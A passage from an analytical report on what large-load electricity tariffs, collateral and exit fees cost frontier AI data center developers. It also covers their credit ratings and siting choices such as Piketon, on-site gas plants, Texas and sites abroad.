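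These figures seem about right or a little low, judging by financing deals. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for five data center projects with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. The second figure is $10.6 million per megawatt, excluding the developers' own money. Other estimates are higher. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

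To turn the purchase price into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor, the fraction an owner must earn each year to get the money back with a return. The factor is 0.24 for servers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, and 0.13 for buildings:

$$0.24 \times 20.5 + 0.13 \times 9.5 \approx 6.2 \text{ billion dollars a year}$$

Most of this is depreciation. If the chips last five years, their straight-line depreciation alone is about $4.1 billion a year.

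Electricity costs far less. The site would owe $620 million a year under GS-5, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI uses 8.34 cents, an average of state industrial prices weighted toward states with many data center projects. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate of $1.3 billion a year from the brokerage Bernstein. That estimate assumes 15 cents and implies that the site runs at full power all year.

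### What the tariff adds

In the E3 model by Feng and colleagues, the demand charge rises from $140 per kilowatt a year under GS-4, Dominion's older rate, to $244 under GS-5. For a 1,000 MW site, that adds $104 million a year. Energy charges also rise by a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which adds $8 million. E3 modeled a 25 MW customer, so these totals assume that a site forty times larger pays the same price per kilowatt. The model also leaves out site-specific costs.

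The other added cost comes from the $1.5 billion of collateral, which the developer has to borrow or give up using elsewhere. Investors charged 8.5% on the part of Anthropic's chip financing that had no outside guarantee, so 8.5% is a reasonable rate for a developer with middling credit. This rate somewhat overstates the cost because Dominion pays interest on cash collateral.

| Yearly cost of a 1,000 MW site | $ million | Share |
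|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | 4,930 | 71.3% |
| Buildings, cooling and land | 1,230 | 17.8% |
| Electricity at the older rate | 510 | 7.4% |
| Higher demand charge | 104 | 1.5% |
| Higher energy charge | 8 | 0.1% |
| Holding $1.5 billion of collateral at 8.5% | 128 | 1.9% |
| Total | 6,910 | 100% |

The last three items come to $240 million. The table leaves out staff, maintenance and taxes, which are small in Epoch AI's model.

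The share depends mostly on the chips. If they last three years, Epoch AI's yearly total rises by about half and the tariff's share falls to 2.3%. If they last seven, the total falls by almost a fifth and the share rises to 4.2%. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, the share is about 2%. It would also be about 2% for a customer with strong credit, who might post $450 million and borrow at 5.75%, the rate on the guaranteed part of the Anthropic deal. If the utility also made the developer pay upfront for a $1 billion line, the share would rise to a little over 5%.

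The burden is heavier at the start. A site that opens a quarter of its capacity, 250 MW, in the first year must still post the full $1.5 billion of collateral, and the added charges are about 8% of that year's cost.

Some sites may avoid the terms entirely. Epoch AI assumes that the computers run at 71% of capacity on average, and a site that averaged 71% of its peak would fall below GS-5's 75% cutoff.

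For a company that owns the chips, these results fit *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), a note by the consultancy CRA, which argues that energy and capacity may be a relatively small factor in a data center's economics. But a leasing developer that owns only the building has a yearly capital cost of about $1.2 billion, and $240 million is a fifth of that. The developer can pass most of the cost on to a tenant once it has one.

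Collateral is harder to pass on, because the developer may owe it before any rent arrives. If lenders cover 80% of a $9.5 billion building, the developer puts in $1.9 billion. Posting $1.5 billion of collateral would raise that to $3.4 billion. The Lake Mariner project, one of the five that will house Anthropic's chips, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% for 378 MW of IT capacity. On Dominion's terms it would owe at least $567 million of collateral, or 18% of that loan.

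### What a few months are worth

A developer choosing between sites weighs the tariff against time. Over a 14-year contract, discounted at 8.5%, the higher rates cost about $0.9 billion in today's money. The collateral costs about $0.64 billion, because the developer hands over $1.5 billion now and gets it back in installments worth $0.86 billion. The total is $1.54 billion, the same as an extra charge of $192 per kilowatt every year. (This ignores the load ramp and the interest on cash, so it is on the high side.)

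The value of opening a month earlier is much less certain. If the site is finished and full of chips but has no power, each month of delay wastes about $513 million of capital cost. If the developer hasn't bought the chips yet, the loss is the profit it would have made. Liu and Mays, in their study of capacity markets, use market prices for computing of $2,100 to $6,000 per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $2,100, the site would have revenue of $16 billion a year and costs of $7 billion. That margin seems too high to assume for every developer, so the table also includes one whose revenue is only 25% above its costs.

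| Basis for the value of one month | Value ($ million) | Delay that costs as much as the tariff | Break-even charge for a six-month wait ($ per kW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue 25% above cost | 144 | 10.7 months | 108 |
| Finished site without power | 513 | 3.0 months | 384 |
| Computing at $2,100 per MWh | 789 | 1.9 months | 591 |
| Computing at $6,000 per MWh | 3,320 | 2 weeks | 2,490 |

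The last column is the extra charge at which a developer would do better to wait six months for an otherwise identical site on the old terms:

$$c^{*} = \frac{m\,V}{a\,K}$$

Here $m$ is the number of months of delay, $V$ is the value of a month, $K$ is capacity in kilowatts, and $a$ is 8.01, which converts 14 years of annual payments into their present value. The current charge of $192 is above the break-even for the thin-margin developer and well below it for the others. So a thin-margin developer would wait the six months, while a frontier developer short of computing capacity would accept the charge.

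These estimates assume that the profit from a lost month is never recovered. If profits instead start later but last just as long, the three values based on profit fall by about a third. That assumption probably understates the loss from delay for frontier training, since a company that trains its next model six months late may lose customers to a rival that didn't wait.

A charge must be much larger to make a developer cancel a project than to make them move it. If revenue were 25% above cost, a site would start losing money at an extra charge of about $1,970 per kilowatt a year, roughly ten times the present one. If revenue were 5% above cost, that charge would be about $585, three times the present one. If computing earned $2,100 per megawatt-hour, the site could absorb a charge of $9,700. Commissions have to tie charges to the cost of service, so they could hardly approve one in the thousands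 of dollars.

By the same arithmetic, a tariff could pay for itself if it shortens the queue. After AEP Ohio's contract step, the remaining developers could in principle get power in 2031 instead of 2033. Even at $144 million a month, those two years are worth about $3.5 billion, more than twice what Dominion's terms cost. The developer benefits only if the utility builds faster. CRA points out that utilities earn a return of roughly 10%, a fraction of what the big cloud companies make on each dollar, so they have much less reason to hurry.

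### The price of walking away

The average cost obscures large differences between projects, because most of the tariff's effect comes from charges that a successful site never pays. A developer that reserves power has the option to build if demand for computing holds up and to leave if it doesn't. That option was nearly free under GS-4, which required only a one-year contract and had no minimum bill, but GS-5 makes developers pay for it.

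Suppose a developer thinks it will walk away soon after signing with probability $p$, would then owe an exit fee $F$, and would otherwise gain $U$ from the project. It should sign only if

$$(1-p)\,U > p\,F$$

If $F$ is $2.2 billion, the middle of the range for the minimum charges owed at signing for the 1,000 MW site, a developer with a 5% chance of leaving needs an expected gain of $116 million. At 50%, the developer needs $2.2 billion. A speculator with an 80% chance of leaving needs $8.8 billion, which is almost the whole cost of the building and more than any plausible lease would provide. The fee costs a committed developer little but removes most of the reason to reserve power speculatively.

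The exit fee deters a developer only if the developer would pay it. A project company with no other assets can go bankrupt and lose only its collateral. With $1.5 billion posted, the speculator's threshold is $6 billion, which is still high enough to deter it. With no collateral, it could walk away at no cost. In practice, the exit fee restrains companies that have other assets to lose, but collateral is needed to restrain those that don't.

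The fee also gives owners a reason to keep existing sites running. Because the minimum charges are due even if a site closes, closing saves only the energy charges and the part of the demand charge above the minimum, about $415 million to $476 million a year. An owner with aging chips would keep the site open as long as it earned more than that amount plus its other running costs. This helps other customers, since Bertolacini and colleagues estimate in an illustrative case that a utility needs about 13 years of a data center's payments to recover the cost of what it built.

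### What a deposit reveals

Before a developer signs anything, the utility can't tell whether the developer is serious. The solution, which economists call screening, is to set terms that a serious applicant will accept and others won't.

A developer that would lose a $50 million deposit by withdrawing has an expected loss of $5 million if it is 90% sure to build and $45 million if it is 10% sure. If a place in the queue is worth, say, $20 million to each developer, only the one likely to build would pay the deposit. Ohio's study fee is far too small to screen out unlikely projects this way.

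A refundable deposit of the same size costs each of them only the interest, which over a year is $2.9 million at 5.75% or $4.3 million at 8.5%. The difference depends on their credit, not on how likely they are to build. Collateral under a large-load tariff falls between the two kinds, since the customer keeps it by paying its bills and forfeits it by defaulting. On Dominion's terms, keeping it posted for the same 1,000 MW building costs from $26 million a year for a strong borrower to $128 million for a weaker one.

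### Who qualifies for the waiver

Ohio goes further and waives collateral for customers that pass its rating and cash tests. The companies that build or rent frontier training capacity fall on both sides of the rating cutoff of A− from S&P and A3 from Moody's.

| Company | Credit standing in 2026 | Rating test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Passes |
| Alphabet (Google) | AA+ | Passes |
| Amazon | AA | Passes |
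| Oracle | BBB− (S&P), Baa2 (Moody's) | Fails |
| Anthropic | BB+ from KBRA, a smaller agency | Fails |
| OpenAI | Seeking its first major ratings | Fails until rated |

*Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) gives the ratings of the three large cloud firms. The collateral rules barely affect these firms. S&P and Moody's rated CoreWeave, the best-known specialist AI cloud firm, below investment grade in 2025, and it would need several upgrades to qualify.

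Oracle builds much of OpenAI's capacity. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk, on July 9, 2026, according to PPC Land. S&P expects Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than it brings in during fiscal 2027, and it called OpenAI a key credit risk. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Oracle mostly couldn't fill empty data centers with its own work, so a utility that accepts Oracle's promise to pay is also relying on OpenAI.

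Moody's affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating in November with a negative outlook, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Baa2 is two steps below A3. In an analysis carried by Euronext, an S&P analyst said that debt above 4.5 times earnings could bring another downgrade, and that the ratio is expected to peak at 4.4.

Some tariffs require less collateral from investment-grade customers, as Bertolacini and colleagues assume in modeling GS-5. Under such tariffs, another downgrade could raise Oracle's requirement per gigawatt from as little as $450 million to $1.5 billion when the company was already short of cash. Bond investors are more worried than the rating agencies. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a newsletter by a commentator who thinks Oracle deserves a much lower rating, reports that insurance against an Oracle default cost about 3% of the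 insured amount per year in mid-November, up from under 0.6% a year earlier. At that price, insuring a $1.5 billion Oracle guarantee would cost $45 million a year. A utility that accepts the guarantee takes on that risk without being paid for it.

Anthropic has the opposite problem, with plenty of cash but a weak rating. KBRA rated it BB+ in June 2026, the top of the junk range (EconoTimes, *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating*, 2026). KBRA saw no free cash flow figures and scored the company's risks without building a full financial model (许, *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report), so the rating was rough. Bankers had been pressing the major agencies for investment-grade ratings for both Anthropic and OpenAI (Rao, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, 2026), but after Anthropic's stock market listing, investment managers expected a BB, one step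 below KBRA's rating. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of commitments through 2045 in its prospectus, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts*, 2026).

Anthropic also held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to EconoTimes (2026). That is 75 times Dominion's collateral for a 1,000 MW site, so Anthropic would easily pass Ohio's cash test but still not qualify for the waiver. It could post the collateral instead, which would tie up 1.3% of its cash for one site and 13% for ten. That would be inconvenient but not a barrier.

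In most cases, though, Anthropic wouldn't be the utility's customer. In the five projects that Epoch AI describes, separate project companies borrow money to construct the buildings, the cloud firm Fluidstack rents them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, but a utility would need its own guarantee. In Ohio, Google's credit could help only if Google also signed the service contract and took on the power bill.

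Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That seems right for a company with a supplier willing to back it financially, and Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced the buildout. But the evidence comes from one company in a strong market. Collateral is probably the biggest constraint for developers that build data centers to lease and have no tenant yet, followed by specialist cloud firms. It affects frontier AI developers indirectly, by leaving them fewer landlords to choose from.

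### If data centers had to supply their own capacity

Large-load tariffs barely affect capacity prices, and some policymakers want data centers to bring their own power plants. Such a plant would cost more than any of the charges above. Liu and Mays cite costs of $2.1 million to $2.3 million per megawatt for gas projects in PJM, so a plant matching a 1,000 MW site would cost over $2 billion, or 7% to 8% of the site's price. Using Epoch AI's factor for buildings to spread that cost over the plant's life gives about $290 million a year.

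Their August 2026 model of such a rule has two markets, one based on PJM and one on a neighbor the size of New York. Both draw on a single stock of turbines and transformers, enough for 8,311 MW of new plants at most, and the model shrinks that stock step by step. PJM's forecast already includes 5,000 MW of new data centers. Under the rule, each megawatt of data center must come with a megawatt of new generation. The core of the model is an identity:

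$$P + \gamma = C + \mu$$

$P$ is the capacity price, $\gamma$ is the premium a data center pays to build its own plant, $C$ is the normal cost of a new plant ($5,500 per megawatt a month), and $\mu$ is the extra that buyers pay because equipment is scarce. If the market price is free to rise, it covers $C + \mu$ by itself, so $\gamma$ is zero and the rule changes almost nothing. But PJM caps $P$ at $8,250 per megawatt a month, so in a bad shortage data centers pay too little unless the rule makes them pay $\gamma$.

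The table shows the results with the cap in place. The gains combine customers' reliability, the value of data centers and the cost of new plants in both markets. The last column covers a different policy that counts only 80% of a data center's peak because the data center agrees to cut the other 20% in an emergency.

| Equipment available (MW) | Data centers connected in PJM without the rule (MW) | With the rule (MW) | Gain from the rule ($ million a month) | Gain from flexibility ($ million a month) |
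|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,311 | 3,590 | 3,590 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 4,156 | 3,590 | 3,590 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 2,493 | 3,590 | 2,493 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| 831 | 3,590 | 831 | 39.1 | 20.3 |

In a mild shortage, the rule only changes who orders the plants. In a severe one, it cuts data center connections by 31% or 77%. The gain comes entirely from keeping data centers off a grid that can't support them. In the worst case, better reliability is worth $87 million a month to other customers, while data centers lose $45 million of value.

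These gains depend on a shortage of equipment, without which the rule has no effect. The rule doesn't address growth from other sources, so if households and ordinary businesses added 10,000 MW, capped prices would still cost society $77 million to $255 million a month with the rule in force. It also shifts some of the problem to the neighboring region, where 203 MW of new plants go unbuilt in the severe shortages because PJM's data centers have taken the equipment. The model covers a single moment and a single kind of power plant, and it assumes that no price would bring more turbines to market and that flexibility costs nothing. When Liu and Mays add a rough cost for interrupted computing, flexibility still produces a gain at their low estimate, but at their high estimate it produces a loss in the milder shortages.

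Flexibility also creates a screening problem, because a data center could promise to cut its use and then not do so. Liu and Mays calculate that PJM's current penalty would cost such a data center an expected $1,188 per megawatt a year, compared with the $99,000 it would save on capacity.

For frontier sites, the model's weakest assumption is how much data centers would pay for capacity. Liu and Mays set the maximum at $29,260 per megawatt a month, about $351 per kilowatt a year, because that figure makes the model reproduce PJM's capped price. The developer with revenue only 25% above its costs earns a profit of about $1,730 per kilowatt. Real data centers would therefore be much less likely to drop out when capacity became expensive, and the equipment limit would start to bind in a milder shortage than the model predicts.

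Price alone wouldn't stop a frontier developer even in the worst case in the table. Capacity there costs about $293 per kilowatt a year, three times the cap, which adds $194 million, or less than 3%, to the yearly cost of a 1,000 MW site. Richer bidders would push the price higher, but no more than 831 MW of plants could be built because there is only enough equipment for that much. Liu and Mays treat all data centers alike, so their model doesn't predict who would get those plants. A company training frontier models would probably outbid an ordinary cloud provider for them.

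## Where developers go instead: siting and on-site power

A frontier developer would rarely save enough on tariff charges to justify moving a site. Some developers still avoid the local utility by building their own power plants or choosing another state. Companies seldom publish their reasons, so most evidence about them comes from the timing of their decisions and from what each place offered.

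### Piketon, where the developer offered to pay

The largest of these projects would connect to AEP Ohio's grid. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans to build its 10 GW campus at Piketon around a federal plant that enriched uranium until 2001. AEP Ohio (2026) announced in March that SB Energy had committed to pay $4.2 billion for new 765-kilovolt lines and that power should reach the site in 2029. New gas plants totaling 9.2 GW would supply most of the electricity. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) put Japan's funding for them at $33.3 billion, under a trade agreement with the United States.

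AEP Ohio's tariff spreads the cost of most upgrades to the wider network across all customers' transmission rates, so SB Energy's offer to pay for the lines goes beyond what the rules require. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the 10 GW campus would cost about $300 billion, and the lines would add only 1.4%.

SB Energy filed to go public in September 2026, which required it to distinguish the agreements it had signed from those it hoped to sign. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, compares the filing with Ohio siting records and satellite images. *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes Nvidia's guarantee.

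| Part of the project | Agreed by late November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | OpenAI has leased 8,024 MW for 20 years, in phases from 2028 to 2032 | Crews had cleared land but laid no foundations by early November |
| Tenant's credit | Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion for 4.25 GW | A guarantor for the other 3.78 GW |
| Gas plants | The two governments have announced the funding | Financing and permits |
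| Power lines | SB Energy has publicly committed to pay | Siting approval, PJM's study and the payment terms |

The lease may cover the whole campus, since the other 2 GW could be power for cooling and other overhead.

SB Energy wrote in a federal permit notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, that the Commerce Department had awarded the funding for the gas plants. But it told investors that it had signed no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding, building, owning or operating them. Both statements could be true, because the planned owner is a separate entity that the Commerce Department would share with an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC). JBIC's screening form for the project covers "up to 9.2 gigawatts".

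In November SB Energy dropped "not yet contracted" from its description of the plants, though it still called them not yet financed or constructed. The same month SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to step back from reservations for power equipment. SB Energy maintains that it can get turbines in time.

Ohio's siting board has scheduled hearings on a first gas plant, of 1.77 GW, for December 10 and January 6. In mid-November, the application for a second, 5 GW plant was still at an early stage, and nobody had applied to build the pipeline to supply the gas. According to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*, the developer plans to have about 2,000 MW of gas power running by the end of 2028 for a data center that would start at 800 MW. The lease also starts in 2028, a year before AEP Ohio expects to deliver power, so the first computers would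 depend on the gas plant or on spare capacity in the old lines that once fed the uranium plant.

If OpenAI left, a loss on the gas plants would fall on their owner and its lenders, because no utility would have them in its rate base. AEP Ohio would own the power lines, so the terms of SB Energy's payments matter a great deal. If SB Energy pays the $4.2 billion upfront, it leaves nothing to strand. If it pays through rates on a 40-year schedule, the first year's charge is about $454 million, and these amounts are still unrecovered when it stops:

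| SB Energy stops paying | Unrecovered cost of the lines |
|---|---|
| After 8 years | $3.4 billion |
| After 20 years, when the OpenAI lease ends | $2.1 billion |

In March AEP Ohio left how it would recover the cost to later regulatory filings. A Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet from the same day said that SB Energy and AEP "will agree to a dedicated data center rate structure", so they had not yet agreed to one. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Who Pays for AEP's Piketon Power Line?* (2026), the group's energy director asked whether the costs would "eventually find their way onto everyone else's bills". SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, answered at the group's August conference by promising "an electron for an electron" and saying that SB Energy would pay for all the transmission itself, according to the association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment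 Should Bring* (2026).

In June a PUCO official asked PJM to speed up the lines through the state agreement approach, a process that New Jersey used for offshore wind, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026). Because the state volunteers to pay under that approach, Ohio's electricity customers would probably have to cover the cost unless the agreement binds SB Energy to reimburse it.

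SB Energy's own credit is weak. It lost $3.2 billion on $139 million of sales in the first half of 2026, and it told investors that it depends substantially on OpenAI. Nvidia's guarantee applies if the tenant becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. That protects the landlord and its lenders, but AEP Ohio would need its own claim. Also guaranteeing the lines would remove most of Ohio's risk and add little to Nvidia's, because their $4.2 billion cost is 4% of what Nvidia has guaranteed.

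The Piketon site has high-voltage lines that a former customer left underused, a federal landlord willing to lease, and money from a trade deal. None of this suggests that a lenient tariff drew SB Energy there. WOUB reported that the company might put some or most of the campus on private land nearby, and the permit notice describes about 2,700 acres of that land. Local politics also helped. More than 100 residents came to the first open house in July, and Inside Climate News found no sign of organized opposition in the county, which has high unemployment.

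SB Energy's offer may also have improved its place in line. AEP Ohio expects to deliver power to Piketon in 2029, while its study gave new data centers in the ordinary queue a date of late 2031. Getting power two years earlier is worth about $3.5 billion per gigawatt even to a thin-margin developer, and the $4.2 billion for lines that serve 10 GW comes to about $0.42 billion per gigawatt. But the 2029 date may slip. *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026) reports that the siting board still had a public hearing on the first line scheduled for late October. AEP Ohio's *Piketon Area Improvements Project* also lists a second 765-kilovolt line and a study of further work in three counties, and every line needs the board's approval.

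### Power plants beside the data center

Other developers in Ohio have chosen on-site generation with no physical connection to the grid. In September 2025 the state approved a 200 MW gas plant for a data center in New Albany, near Columbus (Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025)). In February 2026 it approved a 350 MW plant with about 120 MW of batteries in the state's northwest (Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant* (2026)).

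On November 19, 2026, the board approved two more gas plants for data center campuses in central Ohio (Zuckerman, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*, 2026). One of them, an 800 MW plant, will serve a single campus in Ashville (J News Network, *State approves 800 MW gas plant to power Ashville data center campus*, 2026).

The 200, 350 and 800 MW plants total 1,350 MW, or 24% of the 5,642 MW that developers signed for under AEP Ohio's tariff. Piketon's gas plants would be almost seven times that total. Data center developers now dominate gas construction in the state. Signal Cleveland found that a Carroll County plant permitted to sell power to the regional grid was the first gas plant approved since 2019 that wasn't tied to a data center.

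The tariff doesn't fit the dates well as an explanation for these plants. AEP Ohio had refused new data centers around Columbus since March 2023, and the New Albany project was approved only eight weeks after the tariff took effect, too soon for the tariff's final terms to have prompted it. A developer there had been choosing between its own plant and no power. The later central Ohio projects faced both the tariff and a wait until 2031, and the wait is probably the stronger reason. The plant in the northwest lies outside the moratorium area, so its developer must have had another motive.

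PJM gave developers another reason in 2026 when it proposed that new large customers bring their own supply or be the first to lose power in a shortage. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio asked FERC to apply the proposal only to data centers and cryptocurrency miners (*PUCO urges FERC to require PJM to focus on data centers*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan in October, but developers planning sites that summer couldn't have known it would.

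The best-known frontier site to start this way is Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a disused appliance factory into the training site in about four months in 2024. The city-owned utility could supply only about 8 MW at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power agency, approved a 150 MW supply that November, after the site had opened. Opponents counted as many as 35 turbines and accused xAI of running them without permits. The county permitted 15 in July 2025.

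xAI's choice of turbines does not suggest that it was avoiding a minimum bill. It used them because they arrived sooner than grid power, and it took grid power when it could get it.

#### What an on-site plant costs

Piketon's gas plants would cost about $3.6 million per megawatt, well above the $2.1 million to $2.3 million that Liu and Mays cite for gas projects in PJM. The higher cost may include gas infrastructure or reflect what buyers now pay for scarce turbines. Epoch AI's factor for buildings annualizes this to $471 million a year for 1,000 MW. Fuel would add about $218 million a year, assuming gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (Btu) and the plant uses 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour.

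| Yearly cost for a 1,000 MW site | $ million |
|---|---|
| Own gas plant, no spare units | 689 |
| Own gas plant, 25% spare capacity | 807 |
| Grid power on Dominion's GS-5 terms | 620 |
| Grid power plus the cost of holding full collateral | 748 |

The figures for the gas plants leave out maintenance, and a site with no grid connection needs spare units because turbines break down. The plant is therefore probably more expensive, by perhaps $60 million to $190 million a year. Over 14 years, the larger figure has a present value of about $1.5 billion, which is about what a developer would lose by opening the site ten or eleven months late in the thin-margin case. A developer that expects to wait years for the grid is therefore better off building the plant.

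A site without a grid connection avoids the utility's minimum bill, collateral and exit fee, as well as transmission charges and PJM's capacity price. It also leaves no lines for other customers to pay for. But whoever finances an 800 MW plant for a single customer will want that customer to commit to years of payments, much as a utility does. If the customer fails, the losses fall on the plant's owner and lenders instead of households.

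A utility must still be ready to serve a site that keeps the grid as a backup. This problem led to FERC's co-location order. A large-load tariff covers such a site only if the site's contract capacity includes the backup.

On-site plants can still raise other people's bills. They use turbines that utilities and independent generators also want, and Liu and Mays found that a rule requiring new plants for data centers left a neighboring region short of equipment. SB Energy has promised to offer Piketon's excess generation to the grid, which could lower prices if it builds more capacity than the site uses.

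### Other states and other utilities

Texas is the obvious place to look for developers avoiding strict tariffs. Its share of AEP's contracted load rose from 46% in October 2025 to 64% by February 2026. By July, AEP's Texas utility had agreements for up to 41 GW (Walton 2026, *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas*).

The terms in Texas were looser during the jump. AEP had approved large-load tariffs in Ohio, Indiana, Kentucky and West Virginia, but its filings in Michigan, Texas and Virginia were still pending, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q3 2025 American Electric Power Co Inc Earnings Call*. Statementdog's Chinese summary of the same call, *美國電力 (AEP) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, reports that Texas customers had signed only letters of agreement, though AEP said these also carried financial commitments.

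If developers mainly wanted to sign before strict terms arrived, AEP's contracted load should have grown more in Virginia, where its tariff was also pending. It grew by only about 1 GW there in the same four months, against 23 GW in Texas. The comparison is rough, though, because AEP's Virginia utility serves a part of the state that data center companies have mostly passed over.

Texas has other attractions, including its own grid, a lot of gas, wind and solar power, and plenty of land. An Energy Department loan of up to $3.26 billion will also help by funding upgrades and construction on about 2,800 miles of power lines. The loan closed in July 2026, after the big increase in contracts, so it can't have caused it. Texas became less predictable in August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered his pause on new connections.

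SB Energy's projects allow a comparison between Texas and Ohio. Its first two data centers, Cosmos in Austin and another in Milam County, are under construction in Texas, while Piketon, in Ohio, remains "under development", according to the share filing quoted in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). Cosmos starts with a 50 MW phase and has its material permits. Whatever the tariffs require, a small first phase in a city with a grid nearby is much easier to start than a 10 GW campus that needs new lines.

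Cosmos also shows how a developer can end up outside a state commission's tariff. The city owns Austin Energy, which is upgrading its substation and lines for the project, and the city council sets the utility's retail rates. Memphis also has a city-owned utility. Public and cooperative utilities set many of their own terms, so a developer might find easier ones there.

City utilities and cooperatives have good reason to be strict. A city utility has far fewer customers than AEP Ohio, so each would owe more if a data center left. Suppose a utility with 100,000 households had to recover the first-year charge on an abandoned $1 billion line, and households paid 45% of it. Each household would owe $486, compared with $49 at a utility with a million households. Two cooperatives, Basin Electric and Tri-State, had already asked FERC for special large-load terms, without success.

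No company in these cases has publicly named a tariff as its reason for leaving a state. The closest example is the technology companies' warning to PUCO before it ruled, and they had an interest in making the threat sound serious. Developers might not announce such a reason, since they may want to come back. But a developer that blamed the tariff would have given its trade group useful evidence for the next rate case, so the lack of such statements is probably some evidence that tariffs aren't causing departures.

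### Moving abroad

Training is easier to move than most computing because no user waits for each step. A company copies the training data to the site once, the chips exchange results on site, and the finished model is a file that can be sent anywhere.

Distance adds delay to any service that answers users. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a site 5,000 kilometers away takes at least 50 milliseconds. That hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer, but it matters for a voice assistant and even more for a bank's database, which may make hundreds of round trips for one task. Cloud companies therefore build clusters of data centers close to each other and to their customers, which is one reason so many are in northern Virginia.

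A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them. It can go somewhere far from any big city, such as Abilene or Piketon, but only if several hundred megawatts are available there. That power requirement rules out many sites that would suit a smaller data center.

Training can also move abroad for the same reason. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans for a 1 GW computing cluster in Abu Dhabi and a smaller site in Norway. Cheap energy and local investment probably explain those choices better than any American contract term, and OpenAI kept expanding in the United States as well. Foreign money is also expected to fund American projects, since Japan is supposed to pay for the gas plants in Ohio.

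Export controls limit where companies can build data centers abroad. The United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to a number of countries, including the United Arab Emirates. If a developer has already bought the chips, a two-week licensing delay costs about as much as a year of tariff charges.

Power is no easier to find abroad. Gas turbine makers sell worldwide, so a developer that leaves Ohio for another country faces the same wait for equipment. Many countries also have long waits for grid connections. A company might go abroad if the United States stopped it from building at all, but contract terms worth 2% to 5% of a site's cost give it little reason to leave.

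### Promises to pay

While utilities were filing tariffs, technology companies and the White House were promising that households wouldn't pay for data centers. The Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is the main example, and the Energy Department's fact sheet explains how Piketon would meet its five parts:

- **New power:** the company builds, brings or buys new generation.
- **Delivery:** it pays for new lines and substations.
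- **Unused power:** it pays whether or not it uses the power.
- **Jobs:** it invests in local hiring and training.
- **Emergencies:** it cuts its use or supplies backup power when the grid is short.

The commitments on delivery and unused power resemble a contribution in aid of construction and a minimum bill. The commitment on new power goes further than most large-load tariffs, which barely affect wholesale prices. If companies added as much generation as they used, and did so on time, they would remove much of the upward pressure on capacity prices.

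The fact sheet gives no contract length, collateral or exit fee for Piketon. These terms matter if the project company fails, because a bankrupt company can't keep its promises. A state commission also can't enforce a company's pledge to the White House unless the company puts the same terms into a contract or tariff.

Companies have also made promises to states. On August 7, 2026, SB Energy (2026) wrote to Governor Abbott to support more transparency and accountability for large power users, and said it had come to Texas to pay for the energy infrastructure it needs. The company had a strong reason to sound cooperative, because Abbott ordered his pause on connections the same month.

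In May 2026, Microsoft asked Nevada's utility commission to make such a promise binding through a proposed "Ratepayer Protection Tariff." Large customers would pay for infrastructure built specifically for their projects and would keep paying the standard charges for the wider grid (Wilden (2026), in *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). A tariff like this would apply to every large customer, including companies that never signed a pledge.

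Microsoft's Nevada proposal is consistent with its opposition to AEP Ohio's tariff. In Ohio, it objected to terms that singled out data centers and applied even where the grid had spare capacity. In Nevada, it offered to pay for equipment that clearly serves one customer, which is the easiest cost to assign. Such a rule would also cost Microsoft less than it would cost many of its rivals, because its AAA rating lets it borrow cheaply to pay upfront.

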